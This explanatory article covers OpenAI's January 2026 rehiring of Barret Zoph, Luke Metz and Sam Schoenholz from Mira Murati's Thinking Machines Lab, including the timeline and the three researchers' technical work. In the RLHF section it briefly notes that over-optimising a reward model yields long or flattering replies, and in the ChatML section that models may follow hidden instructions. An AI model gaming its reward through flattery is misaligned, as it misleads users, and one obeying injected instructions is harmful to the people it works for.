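# OpenAI's rehiring of Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz in January 2026

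## What were OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab to each other in January 2026?

On 14 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rehiring the researchers Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz from Thinking Machines Lab, a San Francisco start-up that OpenAI's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati, had launched eleven months earlier. Zoph was its chief technology officer and, like Metz, a co-founder. Schoenholz belonged to the wider founding team. The two companies drew on the same small pool of researchers. Conflicting accounts soon circulated of how Zoph's job at the start-up had ended. By the end of August 2026 Zoph had left OpenAI for Google DeepMind and Metz had left for Meta.

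OpenAI is a frontier lab, meaning it trains AI models that are among the best available, as do Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Thinking Machines Lab wanted to become one. In January 2026 it had a lot of money, a well-known staff and one product, but it had not released a model of its own.

### Murati's departure from OpenAI

Murati joined OpenAI in June 2018 and led the development of ChatGPT, according to Reuters' *Former OpenAI tech chief Murati launches AI startup* (2025). In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and replaced him with Murati on an interim basis. She held the post for a few days before the company appointed a second interim chief and then reinstated Altman. According to Built In's *Meet Thinking Machines Lab*, she and Ilya Sutskever, then the chief scientist, had taken concerns about Altman to the board, but both later signed the petition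 calling for his return.

Murati stayed ten more months, then resigned on 25 September 2024, saying she wanted to "create the time and space to do my own ...". Later that day Altman announced that Bob McGrew, the chief research officer, and Zoph, a vice-president of research, were also leaving. He told staff that the three had decided "independently of each other and amicably" (O'Brien, 2024, *OpenAI Chief Technology Officer Mira Murati and 2 other execs are leaving*). Within five months Zoph was working for Murati again, and McGrew became an adviser to her company, but this does not show that they had a joint plan in September.

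OpenAI's credits for o1, a reasoning model it released that same month, list eight people as executive leadership, including Murati, McGrew and Zoph. Sutskever had already left in May 2024 to start his own company, and John Schulman, another OpenAI co-founder, had moved to Anthropic in August. In *Sam Altman says it’s relentless and all-consuming to run OpenAI teams*, Hetzner (2024) counted only three of OpenAI's original team of eleven still at the company.

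### The founding of Thinking Machines Lab

Murati introduced the new company on 18 February 2025. She had hired about 30 researchers and engineers from OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and other AI companies. Schulman, who had spent about five months at Anthropic, became chief scientist.

Reuters reported that roughly two-thirds of the staff, or about 20 people, came from OpenAI. Contrary Research, the research arm of a venture investor, also gives the figure of 20 in its report *Thinking Machines Lab*. Goldman (2025), in *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati finally unveils her Thinking Machines Lab startup*, wrote of "at least seven" out of 29, but that counts only the former OpenAI people whom Goldman goes on to name, so 20 is the better estimate of the total.

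Six people count as co-founders, and all six had worked at OpenAI.

| Co-founder | Earlier work at OpenAI | Post at Thinking Machines Lab |
|---|---|---|
| Mira Murati | Chief technology officer | Chief executive |
| John Schulman | Co-founder; helped to design ChatGPT | Chief scientist |
| Barret Zoph | Vice-president of research, post-training | Chief technology officer |
| Lilian Weng | Vice-president of research, safety | Co-founder |
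| Andrew Tulloch | Senior technical staff | Chief architect, until October 2025 |
| Luke Metz | Senior technical staff | Co-founder |

Thinking Machines Lab's home page describes its people by what they have built, such as ChatGPT and the Mistral models, but doesn't name them. Lightspeed's *Thinking Machines* and Basis Set's *Thinking Machines*, both published by investors in the company, name the same six co-founders. News coverage in January 2026 often got the list wrong. Some reports called all three returning researchers co-founders. Neowin's *Thinking Machines Lab CTO Barret Zoph returns to OpenAI in surprise move* (2026) said that Schulman was the only key founder left, which overlooks Weng and Murati herself. Kahn and Goldman's *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (2026) correctly reports that Zoph and Metz were co-founders and Schoenholz was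 not.

### What the company had by January 2026

In July 2025 Thinking Machines Lab confirmed that it had raised about $2 billion in a seed round, a young company's first substantial sale of shares to outside investors. The round was the largest of its kind in Silicon Valley up to then. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz led it, and the chip makers Nvidia and AMD took part along with Cisco, Accel, ServiceNow and Jane Street. The company had no revenue or product at the time, according to DealStreetAsia's *No revenue, no product but AI startup Thinking Machines valued at $12b*.

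This round has been valued at both $10 billion and $12 billion. Bloomberg's *Murati’s Thinking Machines Raises Cash at $10 Billion Valuation* (2025) gives the value before the investment, while the $12 billion that the company announced includes the $2 billion of new cash. These figures imply that the new investors received about a sixth of the shares.

A third figure, $50 billion, was a valuation still under discussion just before the departures. Kahn and Goldman note that Bloomberg reported late in 2025 that Thinking Machines Lab was discussing a further round at that valuation, about four times the last one investors had accepted. Keegan, in *Two cofounders leave Thinking Machines Lab to return to OpenAI*, describes the start-up as raising money "reportedly with a $50 billion valuation", which is easy to misread as the valuation of a completed round.

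Thinking Machines Lab's only product was Tinker, a service for fine-tuning AI models, introduced on 1 October 2025. Crouse (2025), in *Mira Murati’s AI Lab Releases Its First Product*, describes a private trial that was free at first, with charges to follow within weeks. The company ended the waiting list and opened Tinker to everyone on 12 December, about a month before the three researchers left.

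The terms "post-training" and "fine-tuning" describe both what Tinker does and the work Zoph was known for. A language model first learns to predict text from an enormous body of writing. At that stage it is awkward to use, because it may respond to a question with more questions. Post-training comes next and makes the model follow instructions, reason and behave as its makers intend. Fine-tuning means training a general model somewhat further so that it does a particular job well.

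Thinking Machines Lab's December announcement, *Tinker*, includes a small example of the idea. It trains Qwen3-VL, a Chinese model that handles pictures and text and that anyone may download and adapt, to name what is in a picture. The user supplies a photograph and the right answer, such as "sunflower". The training procedure compares the model's output with that answer, then slightly changes the numbers inside the model to make the right word more likely next time. The model was reasonably accurate with just one labelled picture for each kind of object, and it improved with more pictures.

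With reinforcement learning, the model would produce its own answer instead of copying one. A program scores each attempt (say, one point for the right name and nothing for a wrong one), and the training adjusts the model towards whatever earned the higher score. This is a roundabout way to teach a model to name flowers. It is more useful where checking an answer is easier than writing a perfect one, as with software that either passes its tests or fails them. AI companies use both methods in post-training, and Tinker offers both to its customers. In effect, the start-up was renting out, on a smaller scale, the kind of work that Zoph had overseen at OpenAI.

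In January 2026, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab competed mostly over researchers, and over what investors believed Thinking Machines Lab might build later. Their products were rarely direct alternatives for a business. OpenAI sold access to its own models. Thinking Machines Lab's Tinker let customers adapt models that other companies had made and released, including Kimi K2 from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI. The December update even let customers use their adapted models with software that follows OpenAI's format.

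Thinking Machines Lab's researchers were already in demand elsewhere. During 2025 Meta tried to buy the company and, when that failed, tried to recruit its staff. Meta approached more than a dozen of them, according to Contrary Research. One was Tulloch, who first turned down a contract worth up to $1.5 billion over six years, according to Built In. He joined Meta in October 2025, the first of the six co-founders to leave. Murati was also hiring from Meta. SiliconANGLE's *Thinking Machines makes its Tinker AI fine-tuning service generally available* (2025) reports that in November she recruited Soumith Chintala, co-creator of PyTorch, a software library widely used by researchers to build AI models.

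### OpenAI's two halves

OpenAI's leadership had changed since Murati left, though Altman was still chief executive. Below him, Mark Chen headed research, shaped its direction with Jakub Pachocki, and decided which projects received computing power. Fidji Simo, the CEO of Applications, ran products and business and reported to Altman.

On paper, Chen's side makes the models and Simo's side turns them into products that people and companies pay for. Post-training doesn't fit neatly on either side. It is research, and often difficult, but it also determines much of what customers notice, such as whether the model follows instructions and how it sounds. A specialist in post-training could plausibly work for either side.

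The boundary between research and product work had caused friction before. Contrary Research quotes a former OpenAI employee on why Murati's venture appealed to people in 2024: "People who like to do research are being forced to do product." But Thinking Machines Lab advertised "research and product co-design", in which the same teams would work on both, and argued that products keep researchers in touch with real problems. It is less clear whether this worked in practice. A former OpenAI researcher who was in contact with the start-up's staff told Kahn and Goldman that there had been frustration there over the product's direction, but that the company had more recently resolved it.

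### Why a few researchers can move a valuation

Thinking Machines Lab had no sales when it raised its $2 billion, so investors were betting on what a particular group of people would go on to make. Based on the 30 or so people it had at launch, it raised about $67 million per employee. That is an upper estimate, because the company had probably grown by the time it raised the money in July. Sutskever's start-up, Safe Superintelligence, raised even more per employee. Hetzner calculates that the $1 billion it raised in 2024 came to $100 million each.

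They were paying partly for know-how. Training a frontier model involves a long series of choices about data, methods and the order of steps, and the companies that have made those choices publish only some of them. Thinking Machines Lab complained on its home page that such knowledge "is concentrated within the top research labs". A company could get around this by hiring people who had worked in those labs, but those people could also leave and take their experience with them.

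Kahn and Goldman observe that venture capitalists generally dislike seeing members of a founding team leave. Founders know better than any investor how the work is going, so a founder's exit looks like bad news even when the founder left for a better offer. The effect is probably worst when a company is trying to sell new shares, as Thinking Machines Lab was in January.

An AI company can recover from losing senior people. When Murati, McGrew and Zoph left OpenAI in 2024, the company was seeking money at a valuation of $150 billion, which the critic Gary Marcus called "absolutely insane" with so many senior people leaving. OpenAI recovered well enough to be hiring some of the same people back sixteen months later. Tulloch's exit from Thinking Machines Lab likewise does not seem to have ended talk of a $50 billion valuation. But Thinking Machines Lab had less to fall back on than OpenAI, which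 had ChatGPT and its customers. Its own service had been open to the public for a month, and it had already lost one of its six co-founders.

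## What was announced on 14 January 2026, and in what order?

Thinking Machines Lab lost two more of its co-founders on Wednesday 14 January 2026. Murati told her staff that she had fired Zoph, and Metz and Schoenholz resigned during the same meeting. The reporter Kylie Robison broke the news of the dismissal on X. Murati then confirmed there that Zoph had left, and 58 minutes later Simo announced that all three men were joining OpenAI. Simo also sent a memo to OpenAI's staff that day.

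Only the posts on X were public. Accounts of what happened inside the two companies came from leaks, some from a single unnamed person, so events early in the day are less certain than those at the end.

### The staff meeting

The fullest account of the meeting is in The Information's *Thinking Machines Exodus Tests Investor Appetite for a $50 Billion Valuation*, which relies on one person familiar with the matter. Murati called an all-staff meeting and announced that she had fired Zoph. During the meeting, Metz and Schoenholz posted separately in the company's internal Slack that they were quitting. This surprised Murati, according to The Decoder's *Thinking Machines could face tough questions from investors after talent exodus*, which draws on The Information's reporting.

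One anonymous source is thin support for this scene, but other reporters confirmed parts of it. Robison's sources also told her that Murati had announced the dismissal at an all-hands meeting that day. The journalist Alex Heath called the meeting "tense" in Sources' *Thinking Machines is nothing without its people*, published the next day. The resignations on Slack have the least support, though nothing that followed contradicts them.

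The time of the meeting is not known. Robison had already reported on it when Murati posted on X at 3:13 p.m. San Francisco time, so Murati must have told her staff about Zoph before then.

### Robison's report and Murati's post

Robison wrote that Thinking Machines Lab had terminated Zoph for "unethical conduct", citing two sources, and that Soumith Chintala would replace him as chief technology officer. Gairola (2026), in *Barret Zoph Reportedly Fired From Thinking Machines By Mira Murati*, credits Robison with the first disclosure. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Is Tearing Apart His Former Colleague’s Startup* also reports that Murati confirmed the exit afterwards. So Zoph's exit and Chintala's appointment were already public when Murati posted.

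Her post began, "We have parted ways with Barret Zoph." The rest was about Chintala, whom she had recruited from Meta two months earlier. She called him a "brilliant and seasoned leader" and a major contributor to the team, and said the company was excited to give him the job.

"Parted ways" could describe either a resignation or a dismissal, and it was much milder than what Murati had reportedly told her staff.

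She did not mention Metz or Schoenholz, as Çıtak (2026) notes in *OpenAI rehires top talent as Murati's $12B startup loses co-founders*. If The Information's source is right about the meeting, she probably knew by then that they were leaving. She may simply have drafted the post before the meeting, or seen no need to announce the departures of two researchers she was not replacing that day. Anyone following the story on X at that point would have thought the company had lost one person.

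### Simo's post

Simo corrected that impression in her post. She welcomed Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz "back to OpenAI" and wrote that the move had been "in the works for several weeks".

She then said that Zoph would report to her, and that Metz and Schoenholz would report to Zoph. That put Zoph two steps below Altman and the other two men three steps below. Mark Chen, the head of research, was not in this chain, and Kahn and Goldman took that as a possible clue to what OpenAI wanted from the three men.

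Simo gave no job titles in the post and did not describe the work. She wrote only that there was "more to come on what they’ll focus on soon". Coverage that week of what the three would do at OpenAI was therefore based on the reporting lines, their past work or unnamed sources.

Zoph shared Simo's post and wrote above it, "Super excited to join the team!"

Neither Simo nor the other executive mentioned Zoph's dismissal. They had announced that he was no longer at one company and would be working at the other, so someone who read only their two posts could have taken this for an ordinary, if abrupt, change of jobs.

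### Working out the times

The time between the two posts can be calculated from their ID numbers. X gives every post a number that includes the time the post was created, according to its developer documentation.

In binary, a post's number starts with the time and ends with 22 digits for the server and the counter. Dividing the number by 2<sup>22</sup> (4,194,304) and dropping the fraction removes those 22 digits, just as doing the same with 1,000 removes the last three digits of a decimal number. The result is the number of milliseconds since a starting point that Twitter chose in November 2010. Computers usually count time from the start of 1970, so the last step is to add the 1,288,834,974,657 milliseconds between the two starting points.

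| Step | Murati's post | Simo's post |
|---|---|---|
| Number of the post | 2011577319295692801 | 2011592010881446116 |
| Divide by 2<sup>22</sup> and drop the fraction | 479,597,406,219 | 479,600,908,966 |
| Add 1,288,834,974,657 | 1,768,432,380,876 | 1,768,435,883,623 |
| Universal time (UTC) | 23:13:01 on 14 January | 00:11:24 on 15 January |
| San Francisco time | 15:13:01 on 14 January | 16:11:24 on 14 January |

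The two results differ by 3,502,747 milliseconds, or 58 minutes and 23 seconds. This agrees with Çıtak, who put the gap at 58 minutes, and with the reporters who rounded it to an hour.

The calculation also explains why sources disagree about the dates. Midnight UTC fell between the two posts, and Çıtak's article, which reproduces both, dates Murati's 14 January and Simo's 15 January, as though OpenAI had waited until the next day. Both appeared on Wednesday afternoon in San Francisco, where Thinking Machines Lab is based, and shortly after midnight on Thursday in Paris, where Heath was writing. The Information's *Thinking Machines’ Personnel Shake-Up* gives the time as "Wednesday night", which fits New York, where it was 6.13 p.m. when Murati posted and 7.11 p.m. when Simo did.

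X assigns these numbers automatically, so neither executive could have backdated a post. But the numbers only record when each post was published, not when Murati decided to dismiss Zoph or when OpenAI made him an offer.

Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hires Three Staffers From Mira Murati’s AI Startup* (2026) appeared at 01:32 UTC, about 80 minutes after Simo's post. It covered both announcements and noted that Zoph would report to Simo. By the end of the evening, Gairola could also draw on Wired's account of Simo's memo.

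### Simo's memo to OpenAI's staff

The memo was internal, but several journalists obtained it. Heath saw a copy and dates it to 14 January. Wired and Bloomberg also reported on it.

Simo told her staff that Zoph had informed Murati on Monday, 12 January, that he was thinking of leaving, and that Murati "fired him today". She had not gone into this much detail on X. So senior people at both companies told their own employees that Murati had fired Zoph. Simo repeated that the hiring had been under way for several weeks, and added that OpenAI did not share Murati's concerns about Zoph's conduct.

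It is unclear whether she sent the memo before or after her public post. She probably wrote it after Robison's report, because she wrote that staff might already have seen claims from unnamed sources about why Zoph was fired.

The memo and the posts give a rough idea of who knew what beforehand. Simo said OpenAI had been working on the hires for "several weeks", which probably means since some time in December. Murati knew by Monday that Zoph might leave. The start-up's investors seem to have known nothing. Several told The Information's Stephanie Palazzolo on Wednesday night that the announcement had caught them completely off guard, while Murati was still trying to raise more money.

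### Thursday and Friday

Heath reported that by Thursday 15 January at least a couple of others had resigned after the all-hands, and further employees were in talks to join OpenAI. His sources expected more to follow, but he called the talks fluid and the final number unclear.

Two researchers, Lia Guy and Ian O'Connell, were also reported that day to be leaving, Guy for OpenAI. Kahn and Goldman, who published on the morning of Friday 16 January, did not say where O'Connell was going. They first attributed news of the two departures to other reports, then a few paragraphs later counted both people among those the company "has lost". The first wording is safer given what was known that Friday, since neither company had announced these departures as they had Zoph's.

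The Decoder counted five people leaving that week, four of them for OpenAI. This matches the names, as Zoph, Metz, Schoenholz and Guy left for OpenAI and O'Connell was the fifth. Three of the five had been on the founding team, and with Tulloch already at Meta, half of the six co-founders had now left.

Heath compared the week to November 2023, when nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to quit unless the board brought Altman back, though he thought the stakes were lower this time. The resemblance is fairly loose. OpenAI's employees acted together and got the board's decision reversed. A handful of people left Thinking Machines Lab, but there is no sign that they were trying to get Zoph reinstated, and he already had a job to go to.

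### Mistakes in the coverage

Zoph's dismissal and the announcement of his new job at OpenAI both came on 14 January 2026. Simo said the hires had been "in the works for several weeks", meaning that OpenAI had begun arranging them several weeks before that date. Some accounts misread this and say that OpenAI rehired the three men several weeks after Zoph's dismissal.

The 58 minutes are the time between two posts, not the time OpenAI took to hire Zoph after Murati fired him. Murati had fired him before the first post, and if Simo's account is right, OpenAI had begun its preparations long before either post. Gairola's headline, in which Zoph "immediately" returns to OpenAI, encourages the misreading, as does Çıtak's remark that the sequence showed how rapid the move was.

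Simo posted about Zoph's return first, and Zoph's post was a reply to hers. Neowin reported instead that Zoph announced his return himself and Simo confirmed it. Simo promised details of the men's roles "soon", but Neowin reported that she had promised them in the "coming months".

Kahn and Goldman mistakenly call Zoph "Brett" at one point, and Gairola's summary of Simo's post mentions Zoph and Metz but leaves out Schoenholz. The omission matters a little more, because it makes the move look as if it involved only two departing co-founders, when Simo had announced three people, with Zoph in charge of the other two.

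## Who are the three researchers, and what had they done at OpenAI?

Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz all worked at Google Brain, then one of Google's two main AI research groups, before joining OpenAI. Zoph and Metz arrived in the second half of 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and left about two weeks apart in the autumn of 2024. Both worked on post-training. Schoenholz seems to have worked on an earlier stage, but much less public information is available about him.

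OpenAI reveals little about how it builds its main models, but it publishes lists of the people who worked on them. Four cover the period: those in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), *GPT-4V(ision) technical work and authors* (2023) and *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), and its credits for o1.

| Model and release | Zoph | Metz | Schoenholz |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Overall training lead for reinforcement learning and alignment | Infrastructure lead and ChatML format lead in the same group | Not listed |
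| GPT-4V (GPT-4 with vision), September 2023 | One of 18 people in deployment, alignment and post-training research | The same | Not listed |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Post-training organisation lead, with Schulman | Post-training lead, with Liam Fedus | Optimisation lead, with Daniel Levy |
| o1, September 2024 | Executive leadership | Contributor | Not listed |

The lists are better evidence of what people worked on than of how important their contributions were. The categories change from one model to the next, and a "lead" may have run a large team or been responsible for a single component.

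### Zoph at OpenAI

Zoph came from the natural language group at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute and joined Google Brain in 2016. *OpenAI前研究员巴雷特·佐夫重返谷歌，助力Gemini研发* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, dates his move to OpenAI to August 2022, while other accounts give September. In his farewell note, which Neowin's *OpenAI leadership shakeup* reproduces in full, Zoph wrote that he "got to join right before ChatGPT", which fits either month.

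In the same note he wrote that he had helped to build the post-training team "from scratch with John Schulman and others" and later ran it. The team's best-known method was reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people have to score the model's replies, because a program can't check whether a reply is helpful the way it can check whether a model has named a flower correctly.

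First, people write good replies to sample requests, and the model learns to imitate them. Next, the model produces several replies to one request and people rank them. Those rankings train a second network, the reward model, to give any reply a score. If it scores two replies r<sub>A</sub> and r<sub>B</sub>, it predicts that a person will prefer A with probability

1 / (1 + e<sup>−(r<sub>A</sub> − r<sub>B</sub>)</sup>)

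Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Training moves the scores until the predictions match people's choices as closely as possible. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the original model towards replies that earn high scores. But the reward model only estimates what people like, so training too hard for high scores will produce replies, such as long or flattering ones, that score well because of its mistakes.

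OpenAI had already used this method in early 2022 for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The GPT-4 report credits 14 people with that foundational work, not including Zoph or Metz. When the two joined, OpenAI had a working method and needed to turn it into a product.

Zoph's title on GPT-4, "overall training lead", applied to the reinforcement learning and alignment group, not to the whole model. Schulman was that group's overall lead. Jakub Pachocki was the overall lead for pre-training, the first and more expensive stage, in which the model learns to predict text. OpenAI also lists Zoph under eight narrower headings, including training data, the main training runs, refusals and the evaluation of ChatGPT.

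By 2024 Zoph was probably more of a manager. He and Schulman led the post-training organisation for GPT-4o, while Fedus and Metz had the title of post-training lead. The o1 credits list him among the executives, with "organization" after his name. By then he was vice-president of research for post-training.

Zoph and Schulman described ChatGPT's post-training in a talk at Stanford on 28 January 2025. The abstract on Stanford HAI's event page, *ChatGPT and the Art of Post Training* (2025), covers fine-tuning for conversation, alignment problems and the difficulty of running the resulting model at scale. It also lists factual accuracy among the open problems. The page gives Zoph's OpenAI title, which was four months out of date. Three weeks later, Murati introduced her company, with both speakers on its staff.

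### Zoph's departure in September 2024

Zoph announced that he was leaving OpenAI on Wednesday 25 September 2024, the same day as Murati and McGrew. Altman told staff that the three had decided independently. He wrote that Murati had told him of her decision only that morning and that, given her timing, "it made sense to now do this all at once", so that the company could hand over to new leaders. If that is right, Altman chose the joint announcement, and the shared date is little evidence of whether the three had coordinated. Altman also had an interest in giving a reassuring account.

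Zoph called his departure "a personal decision" about the next phase of his career. He thanked Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, for their support, and especially McGrew, whom he called an excellent manager. He did not mention Murati or hint that he was leaving to follow her, but this is weak evidence of his plans, since he was soon working for her. He criticised nothing and wrote that he was "very optimistic" about OpenAI's future, so at least publicly he left on terms that would have made it easy to go back.

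Some later accounts get this departure wrong. 凤凰网 reports that Zoph announced on 26 September 2024 that he was leaving Google. His own note begins by saying that he had decided to leave OpenAI, and he had left Google about two years earlier. The date is probably a day late because it was already Thursday in China when he announced it. O'Brien correctly reported both the company and the day for the Associated Press at the time.

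### Metz at OpenAI

Metz left after two years at OpenAI, according to McKay's *Liam Fedus to Lead Post-Training at OpenAI as Luke Metz Departs*. McKay wrote this in the week after OpenAI released Canvas, a writing and coding tool, on 3 October 2024, so Metz announced his departure about two weeks after Zoph did and had probably joined in autumn 2022. Fried (2026), in *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*, also says he left in 2024, and adds that he left to join Murati.

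He was the infrastructure lead for the reinforcement learning and alignment group on GPT-4. Infrastructure here means the software that runs the training. Pre-training uses text that already exists, but in reinforcement learning the model has to write replies and another program has to score them before the system can adjust the model. If either step is slow, many expensive chips sit idle.

He also led work on ChatML, a format for conversations. A language model receives a conversation as one long string of text, and the words alone don't reliably show which parts are the developer's instructions, the user's question or the model's own earlier replies. ChatML adds markers that show where each message begins and ends and who wrote it, so post-training can teach the model to treat those messages differently. A chatbot that can't tell its instructions from its user's messages is difficult to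 control. The markers don't solve this problem completely, because a model may still follow instructions hidden in a message that should not have that authority.

Metz had a more senior role by the time of GPT-4o, which handles sound and pictures as well as text. He and Fedus were its two post-training leads, and he was also one of four leads for the infrastructure that extended post-training to sound and pictures. Four months later, the credits for o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, listed him as a contributor, the lowest of three tiers after "foundational" and "core" contributors. There is no sign that he had a large part in it.

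Fedus replaced Zoph as head of post-training. In about two weeks, OpenAI had lost the head of the team and one of the two people who had led its work on GPT-4o.

### Schoenholz at OpenAI

Schoenholz is listed in only one of the four lists, and only once, as an optimisation lead for GPT-4o. He is absent from the earlier lists, so OpenAI probably hired him between the release of GPT-4 in March 2023 and that of GPT-4o in May 2024, though he could have been there earlier without working on the models those lists cover. His departure date is also uncertain, but he had presumably left by February 2025, when Murati introduced the company whose founding team included him.

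The title gives some idea of the work. Optimisation means changing a model's parameters, the numbers inside it, so that its errors shrink. This involves deciding, among other things, how large each change should be. Suppose a model has a single parameter, w, and its error is w<sup>2</sup>. The slope of the error is 2w, and each training step subtracts some fraction of that slope from w. With a fraction of 0.1, every step multiplies w by 0.8, and after ten steps w has fallen from 1 to about 0.11. If the fraction is 1.1, every step multiplies w by −1.2, so after ten steps w has grown to about 6.2 and the model is worse than when training began.

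A frontier model has a very large number of parameters, and no simple formula gives the right step size. Researchers rely on theory, smaller trial runs and experience to choose it, because a bad choice can waste weeks of computing. OpenAI lists the optimisation leads next to the architecture leads and separately from the post-training leads, so Schoenholz was probably working on the main training of the model. He and Zoph may have had little to do with each other's daily work.

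### Zoph's research: networks that design networks

All three men were known to other researchers before OpenAI hired them. Zoph's reputation began with *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (Zoph and Le, 2016), a paper from November of his first year at Google Brain. Zoph and Le used one neural network to decide how many layers another should have, how large they should be and how they should connect, instead of leaving those choices to a human designer.

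This second network, the controller, writes out a design as a list of choices, one after another. The system then builds the network described, trains it and measures its accuracy on examples kept aside for the purpose. As the survey *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019) explains, each item in the list counts as an action in reinforcement learning, and the accuracy is the reward. The controller can't learn by ordinary means, because there is no smooth slope to follow from "seven layers" to "eight layers". Instead, the system adjusts the controller's parameters in proportion to

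(R − b) × ∇ log P

where P is the probability that the controller gave to its own list of choices, ∇ log P is the direction in which those choices become more likely, R is the accuracy of the finished network and b is the average accuracy of recent ones. Suppose recent designs have averaged 93%. A design that reaches 94% makes (R − b) positive, so the controller becomes more likely to make those choices again. One that reaches 92% makes it less likely to.

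The best design had an error rate of 3.65% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten categories. That was 0.09 percentage points better than the previous best model of a similar kind, or nine fewer mistakes on the 10,000 test pictures. A second search produced a component for language models that beat the one most researchers were using.

The gain was tiny for the amount of computing used. Another survey, *Neural Architecture Search* (2018), reports that the search took 800 graphics processors three to four weeks, equivalent to 46 to 61 years on one processor. It also credits the paper with making architecture search a mainstream subject, and describes how other researchers quickly found methods that needed less computing. Zoph and other colleagues developed one that searched for a small building block on CIFAR-10, then stacked copies of it to handle larger pictures. This avoided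 running the whole search on a much bigger set of images.

The method is similar to the one Zoph later used on ChatGPT. In both, a network generates a sequence, something outside the network scores the result, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring sequences more likely. The main difference is that the earlier method's score was an image classifier's accuracy, which a program can measure, while ChatGPT's came from a reward model that estimates what people want.

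### Zoph's research: Switch Transformers

In January 2021 Zoph published *Switch Transformers* with Fedus, who later succeeded him at OpenAI. In most language models, every token (a word or part of a word) passes through all the parameters, so a larger model needs more computation for each token. *Switch Transformers* simplified an older idea, called a mixture of experts, so that a model could grow without needing more computation per token.

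They replaced one part of some layers with many parallel sub-networks, called "experts". For each token, a small router gives every expert a probability and sends the token to the expert with the highest one. The layer multiplies that expert's output by its probability, so the router can be trained along with the rest of the model. With 64 experts, that part of the layer has 64 times as many parameters, but each token still uses only one expert's parameters.

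The obvious danger is that the router sends nearly everything to a few favourites. To discourage this, the training adds a penalty based on

N × (f<sub>1</sub>P<sub>1</sub> + f<sub>2</sub>P<sub>2</sub> + … + f<sub>N</sub>P<sub>N</sub>)

where N is the number of experts, f is the share of tokens each one receives and P is the average probability the router gives it. With four experts and an even split, the sum comes to 1. If one expert takes everything, it comes to 4.

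Fedus and Zoph reported that their models pre-trained up to seven times faster than comparable versions of T5, an earlier Google language model, on the same computing resources. They also trained models with up to a trillion parameters. Each token uses only a small part of that total, so the count isn't directly comparable to an ordinary model's. The computers still have to store all the parameters and move tokens to whichever machine holds the right expert. Mixtures of experts have since become a common design for large language models.

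### Metz's research: image generation and learned optimisers

Before he joined Google, Metz worked at indico Research in Boston, where he wrote his best-known early paper with Alec Radford and Facebook's Soumith Chintala. A little over ten years later, Chintala replaced Zoph as chief technology officer of Thinking Machines Lab on the day Metz resigned from it.

The paper concerned generative adversarial networks, which learn to make pictures through a contest. A generator turns random numbers into a picture. A discriminator looks at real and generated pictures and estimates the probability, D, that each is real. It trains to make

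log D(real picture) + log(1 − D(generated picture))

as large as possible, while the generator trains to make it small. Each improves by exploiting the other's weaknesses. In practice the contest often broke down, for instance because the generator found one picture that worked and produced it over and over.

In *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks* (2015), Radford, Metz and Chintala built both networks from convolutional layers, which slide a small filter across the whole picture so that the same few parameters can detect an edge wherever it appears. *A Chronological Survey of Theoretical Advancements in Generative Adversarial Networks* (2023) calls their design, known as DCGAN, the first practical and scalable GAN and considers more stable training its biggest contribution. The networks also learned features, from parts of objects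 up to whole scenes, that other researchers could reuse for tasks such as recognising what was in a picture. Other methods have long since overtaken DCGAN for making pictures.

At Google Brain, Metz spent much of his time on learned optimisers. The usual formulas for updating a network's parameters are designed by people and have settings, such as the step size, that must be chosen for each job. Metz wanted to replace the formula with a small neural network that uses information about each parameter, including the current slope of the error and its recent history, to calculate the change to make.

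This requires training on two levels. In the inner loop, the learned optimiser trains an ordinary network. In the outer loop, the researchers measure how well that went, adjust the optimiser, and repeat with many other networks. Each adjustment may take thousands of inner steps, so the process requires an enormous amount of computation. Metz and his colleagues used about 4,000 TPU-months for VeLO, the largest of these projects, which they published in November 2022. A TPU is Google's own AI chip, and a single one would have needed more than 330 years. VeLO could train many kinds of network without anyone tuning its settings, but it did less well on jobs much larger or longer than those it was trained on. Those jobs matter most to frontier labs, and VeLO did not replace the hand-designed rules there.

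### Schoenholz's research: signals, wide networks and physics

Schoenholz came to machine learning from physics, and his best-known early work treats a neural network rather like a physical system. *Deep Information Propagation* (2016), which he wrote with three colleagues, examines what happens to a signal as it passes through a deep network before training, when the network's parameters are still random.

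When a network is given two slightly different pictures, each layer multiplies the difference between them by roughly the same factor, which depends on how widely the random parameters vary and how strongly each unit responds to its input. At 0.9 per layer, less than 1/37,000 of the difference is left after 100 layers, and the network can't distinguish the pictures. At 1.1, the same calculation makes the difference nearly 14,000 times larger, although in a real network it stops growing once it is no longer small. Tiny, meaningless variations then swamp the signal. The same factor governs the corrections that travel backwards through the network during training, so very deep networks are trainable only when it is close to 1.

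In practice, the theory lets researchers calculate a good starting point before training. In 2018 Schoenholz and other colleagues used an extension of it to train a plain convolutional network with 10,000 layers, without the shortcuts between layers that such depth normally requires. Nobody needed a network that deep, but it was a severe test of the theory.

Neural Tangents, a software library that he and colleagues released in 2019, deals with width. As the layers of a network become wider, its behaviour under training gets simpler, and in the limit of infinite width one can write down the result without running the training at all. For a common type of training, the average prediction for a new example x is

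K(x, X) K(X, X)<sup>−1</sup> Y

X stands for the training examples, Y for their correct answers and K for a measure of how similar two examples are for that kind of network. Suppose two training examples have answers +1 and −1, and each has a similarity of 1 to itself and 0 to the other. A new example with similarities of 0.8 and 0.2 to them gets the prediction 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Neural Tangents computes K for a given network design. Real networks have finite width and often learn in ways this limit leaves out, so the library was more useful for understanding networks than for building products.

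Schoenholz returned to physics with JAX MD, also from 2019, which simulates the movement of atoms and other particles. The user writes a formula for the system's energy, and JAX, Google's numerical computing software, automatically calculates the slope of that energy. The force on each particle is minus the slope. Because JAX can also calculate slopes through an entire simulation, researchers can look for changes to the particles that would produce a desired arrangement.

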